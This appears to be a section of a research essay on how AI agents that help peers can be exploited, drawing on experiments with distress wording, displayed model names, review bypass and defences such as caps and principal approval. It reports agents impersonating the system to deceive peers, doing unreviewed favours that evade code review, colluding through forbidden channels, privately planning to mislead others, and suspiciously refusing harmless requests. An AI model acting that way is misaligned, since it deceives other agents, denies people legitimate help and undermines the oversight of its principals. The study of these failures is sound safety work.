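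The formula also implies that payment would do no damage if everyone valued money equally, because σ*m* would be zero and all the remaining differences in willingness would come from *v*. Similarly, a developer who knew exactly how much an agent valued its reward could allow for that when interpreting its help. She rarely knows this, and the truthful price of 4 points depends on the same unknown value. Help is better evidence when the agent has no reason to expect a reward for it, provided that helping requires the agent to give something up and that the agent hasn't guessed that someone is checking.

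## How others can exploit an agent that pays to help

When an agent is trained to give something up for those in need, others have a reason to pretend to be in need. The agent rarely observes need directly, so it relies on signals such as a message, a name or a request. If a signal reliably brings machine time or money, people and other agents can gain by faking it.

In the running example, the agent loses 3 points by helping, and the benefit is worth *w* × *b* = 4. Suppose a share *q* of requests are genuine and the rest bring negligible benefit. An agent that agrees to every request gains an average of 4*q* − 3 points per request, which is positive only when *q* is above 0.75. So if more than a quarter of requests are fake, an agent that can't tell which ones are should refuse them all, even though some come from people who need help.

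### Distress

Cassel and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 that about 12 minutes remained in its session and that its coding task would take nearly all of that time. Another agent, which was working on a difficult proof, then sent it a message. Claude could reply or continue its own work. The researchers wrote five versions of the message and collected 150 decisions for each.

| Distress | What the other agent reported | Claude replied |
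|---|---|---|
| None | Steady progress | 1.3% |
| Mild | Slow going, but it has a path | 0% |
| Moderate | It isn't clicking, and the agent is regrouping | 0.7% |
| High | Stuck for hours, frustrated, doubts it can finish | 94.7% |
| Extreme | Stuck, exhausted and demoralised | 100% |

The jump between the third and fourth rows may have little to do with distress. A separate model rated all five messages on a scale from 0 to 3 and gave both the moderate and the high version a 2. The clearer difference is that one agent is regrouping and the other is stuck. Help probably benefits a stuck agent more, so Claude's change of behaviour may be sensible. But rewording a sentence or two was enough to raise the reply rate from under 1% to about 95%.

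This experiment shows that Claude is sensitive to such wording. Helping only meant posting a reply, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude would give up anything more valuable than a few minutes. No peer was trying to exploit Claude, but the researchers had made up every message, and Claude had no way to check whether anyone was stuck. If the same sentences got the sender machine time, an agent rewarded for finishing its jobs could learn to write them without intending to deceive, because training would strengthen whatever wording came before the reward.

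An agent that responds to requests more than to need will neglect peers that rarely ask for help, even if nobody lies to it. On the shared cluster, every newcomer was equally unable to run its jobs, but Grok 4.3 asked for resources in only 23% of its sessions as the newcomer, while the other models asked in 86 to 100%. The agents that held the queue gave up about 10% of their jobs when the newcomer was Grok and 21 to 28% when it was another model.

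### A familiar name

Others could also exploit Claude's habit of giving more to a purchasing desk labelled as Claude. Cassel and colleagues ran 80 sessions for each combination of the peer's real model and its displayed name. The table shows how often Claude gave money.

| Peer's real model | Shown as Claude Opus 4.8 | Shown as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

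A GPT-5.5 peer was about twice as likely to get money when it appeared as Claude. In 10 of 40 sessions from a repeat of the all-Claude version, summaries of Claude's reasoning included the peer's identity as a reason for giving. For example, Claude reasoned that copies of the same model weren't really competing, or that it could trust such a copy.

It can be reasonable to trust a copy of yourself more than a stranger, but a displayed name is weak evidence of who the peer is. In this experiment the researchers changed the name, and the peers never pretended to be anyone else. A peer that could choose its own name would therefore gain by choosing Claude's, though nobody has tested this here. Appeals to kinship don't always work. In the CI/CD setting, one Claude refused another that had appealed to their shared identity, because it thought such arguments weaken the boundaries between roles.

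A developer could remove the bias by hiding the names, but the agent could then no longer recognise a peer that had cheated it before.

### Posing as the system

Some peers lied to get resources. On the shared cluster, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent ten messages that impersonated the system. In one, it told a Kimi K3 agent that the simulation had ended with a perfect score and that the agent should cancel its jobs. The recipients generally recognised that the messages came from the peer and refused. The Kimi agent later lost a job to a real hardware failure, which it could distinguish from the peer's invented failures because the scheduler had reported the real one.

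These forgeries were crude, and no training had rewarded Gemini for making them work, so the refusals are weak evidence of how agents would handle a practised liar. They do show that an independent record helps. The cluster's permissions were an even stronger safeguard, blocking all 153 attempts to alter another agent's jobs. Where permissions are that tight, an agent can gain access to another's resources only by persuading the agent that controls them.

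### Favours that bypass review

An agent that isn't allowed to change something can get another agent to change it. In the shared code repository that Choudhury and colleagues built, file owners often made changes for their peers when the reviewer was unavailable. Every agent stayed within its permissions, yet the changes went in without review. Computer security has a related problem called the confused deputy, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

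Choudhury and colleagues ran this with four models. At least one favour occurred in 59% of runs in their artificial repositories and in 95% of runs in repositories adapted from real projects. Half of the tasks in the artificial repositories were traps that could break something for an absent team, though each had a safe alternative. In one trap, the requester needed larger pages of data for its own service, and the owner raised the limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service instead of adding a separate setting.

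The researchers counted a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests failed and undoing the favour fixed them. Each run began with two warm-up tasks while the reviewer was still available. In half of the runs the tasks were harmless, and in the other half they were traps and the reviewer rejected harmful changes.

| Model | Harmful share of favours in traps, after harmless warm-ups | After warm-ups with traps |
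|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70% | 52% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75% | 43% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 0% | 1% |

Overall, 44% of the favours in traps did harm. For three of the models, the rate was much lower after warm-ups with traps, which suggests that a few examples of what a reviewer would reject can make helpers more careful. Claude usually found the safe alternative, but it was no better at respecting the review process. In the real repositories, it did favours in 89% of tasks, the highest rate of the four models.

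The requesters in these tests had genuine needs, and the harm was accidental. A malicious requester could presumably cause harm in the same way, and might not have to ask the owner directly. DeepSeek's owners volunteered more than 80% of their favours after reading requests addressed to someone else.

### Sacrifice for a bad cause

A generous agent can also make sacrifices for a project that nobody should help. In the July 2026 Hugging Face attack, some agents gave up their own scores to help peers, though people disagree about why. One investigator, writing in the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot.

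One explanation is that the agents cared about others. METR, which took part in the investigation, wrote that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues are unsure whether this inclination reflects concern for the peers' welfare. If the agents thought of the whole group as themselves, giving up one agent's score would be closer to self-interest than to altruism.

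Some people defend a version of this second view in which the sacrifice is rational for each agent. In the discussion of *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, one argument is that a commitment to sacrifice, like a selfish gene, can do well if each sacrifice helps several agents with the same commitment. A sceptic replied that these agents couldn't bind themselves and had no reason to expect further rounds, so a self-interested agent should have put its own task first. *Liquid Intelligence* argues that the view predicts more cooperation between copies of a model and that public goods games, including some with a model from the incident, contradict this, though it acknowledges that the full results are more complicated. Claude's preference for peers with its own name supports the prediction, but Claude wasn't the model involved in the incident.

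A third explanation is that the agents learned the behaviour from training on group outcomes. Suppose each agent's reward is the sum of everyone's scores. An agent that gives up 1 point so that two others gain 1 each raises its own reward by 1. This is the prosocial sum at *w* = 1, and the agents could keep behaving this way in a later test where each has only its own score. OpenAI has said that it trains groups of agents to communicate on a shared task, and that it believes this training led some agents to collaborate through channels they weren't supposed to use. That makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish that the agents shared a reward. Agents trained to follow assignments from other agents might also neglect their own scores when a peer told them to.

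Knowing why an agent helps matters for preventing exploitation, because an exploiter would fake something different in each case. If the agent helps out of concern for others, someone could exploit it by feigning distress. If it helps because of a shared identity, they could use a false name. If group training is responsible, it might be enough to make a harmful project look like teamwork. A researcher could test these explanations by giving the same agent three chances to help at the same cost: a needy stranger, a copy of itself that needs little, and a teammate working toward a common goal. She should also vary whether anyone tells the agent to help.

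### Conditional help

An obvious defence is to help only those who have behaved well, as models trained with Advantage Alignment do in repeated games. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show in *Social Priors* why this may be necessary and how it can go wrong. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI assistants. One copy's documents described users as mostly wanting to help others, and another's described them as mostly wanting to exploit others.

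The copies then played a trust game in which they could send up to $10 to a person. The money tripled on the way, and the person could return some of it. If the person had a record of ten fair exchanges, the trusting copy sent about $8.60 and the suspicious one $7.30. After ten exploitative exchanges, the trusting copy sent $4.30 and the suspicious one $0.08. Both sent less to a person with a record of ten exploitative exchanges, but the trusting copy responded erratically, since it sent nothing after only three such exchanges and $4.30 after ten.

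Unconditional cooperation has dangers, but training a helper to expect exploitation may turn it into an exploiter. In a simulation where five agents shared a limited resource, putting one suspicious copy among four ordinary ones led all 15 groups to exhaust the resource within a year. In every run, the suspicious copy privately planned in the first month to mislead the others.

Suspicion also hurts honest people. The suspicious copy attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models, and it was slower to revise this view after seeing the user's earlier requests. Even a well-calibrated agent that relies on records would wrongly refuse newcomers and people who have changed their ways. If it demands favours in return, it would also wrongly refuse people who are too poor or not around long enough to return them. An exploiter may be able to start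 again under a new name.

### Verifying need

Checking a request directly avoids the problem of missing records. Suppose 70% of requests are genuine. In the running example, an agent that agrees to all of them loses 0.2 points per request on average. If the agent first runs a perfect check that deducts 0.3 points, it helps only when the need is real and gains an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per request. If the check deducts more than 0.7 points, the agent does better by refusing every request.

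On a shared cluster, an agent can easily check a claimed need, because the scheduler lists whose jobs are waiting. A developer could train the agent on pairs of cases that contain the same plea, where the scheduler's record confirms the need in one case and contradicts it in the other. An agent that responded only to the plea would get half the cases wrong. This wouldn't work for distress, which leaves no comparable record. If the agent required proof, it would wrongly refuse people whose need is private, who can't document it, or whose deadline passes during the check.

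### Caps on what the agent may give

A cap on giving limits the damage when a fake request succeeds. It should apply to the total an agent gives away each day as well as to each gift, or an exploiter could ask for many small gifts. But a faker can then use up the day's allowance, and the agent will wrongly refuse an honest person who asks later. A cap also makes the agent refuse people with unusually large needs, who may be the ones for whom *b* is highest.

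In Choudhury and colleagues' tests, telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped all favours, so the instruction was close to a cap of zero. The blocked requesters then finished none of their tasks, compared with 86% before.

Capping the agent's own cost also doesn't prevent harm to others, since one small edit can raise the page limit for every service. In a separate test made up entirely of traps, Choudhury and colleagues penalised harm directly. The harmful share of favours fell from 44% to 24%, but the share of tasks with a favour also fell, from 78% to 71%, and in one case the agent withheld a safe favour. Telling agents which earlier edit had broken something worked better. The harmful share fell to 21% and the share of tasks with a favour rose to 87%, though this feedback comes only after the damage.

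### Asking the principal

The principal who would bear the cost can also decide whether to help. In the closest test of this, Choudhury and colleagues kept the reviewer available throughout. Unreviewed favours fell from 54% of tasks to none, and the share of tasks that requesters completed rose from 54% to 93%.

That reviewer was a program that always answered and approved only harmless changes. A human principal may be asleep, or may approve requests without reading them if she receives fifty a day. The same plea could also fool her. This rule would most hurt people with urgent needs and strangers whose welfare the principal values less than the developer thinks she should.

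The rule also has to apply to the helper. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to send requests only to the unavailable reviewer, the agents stopped asking owners directly, but owners still did favours in 61% of tasks because they could see the requests in a shared channel. Removing the channel cut favours to 20% of tasks, and requesters then completed only 20% of their tasks.

A developer could let the agent decide on its own whether to help when the cost is small and the need is easy to check, and require it to get permission in all other cases. For emergencies, the principal could approve a limited amount in advance, so that someone whose job will fail at 3 a.m. doesn't have to wait for her to wake up.
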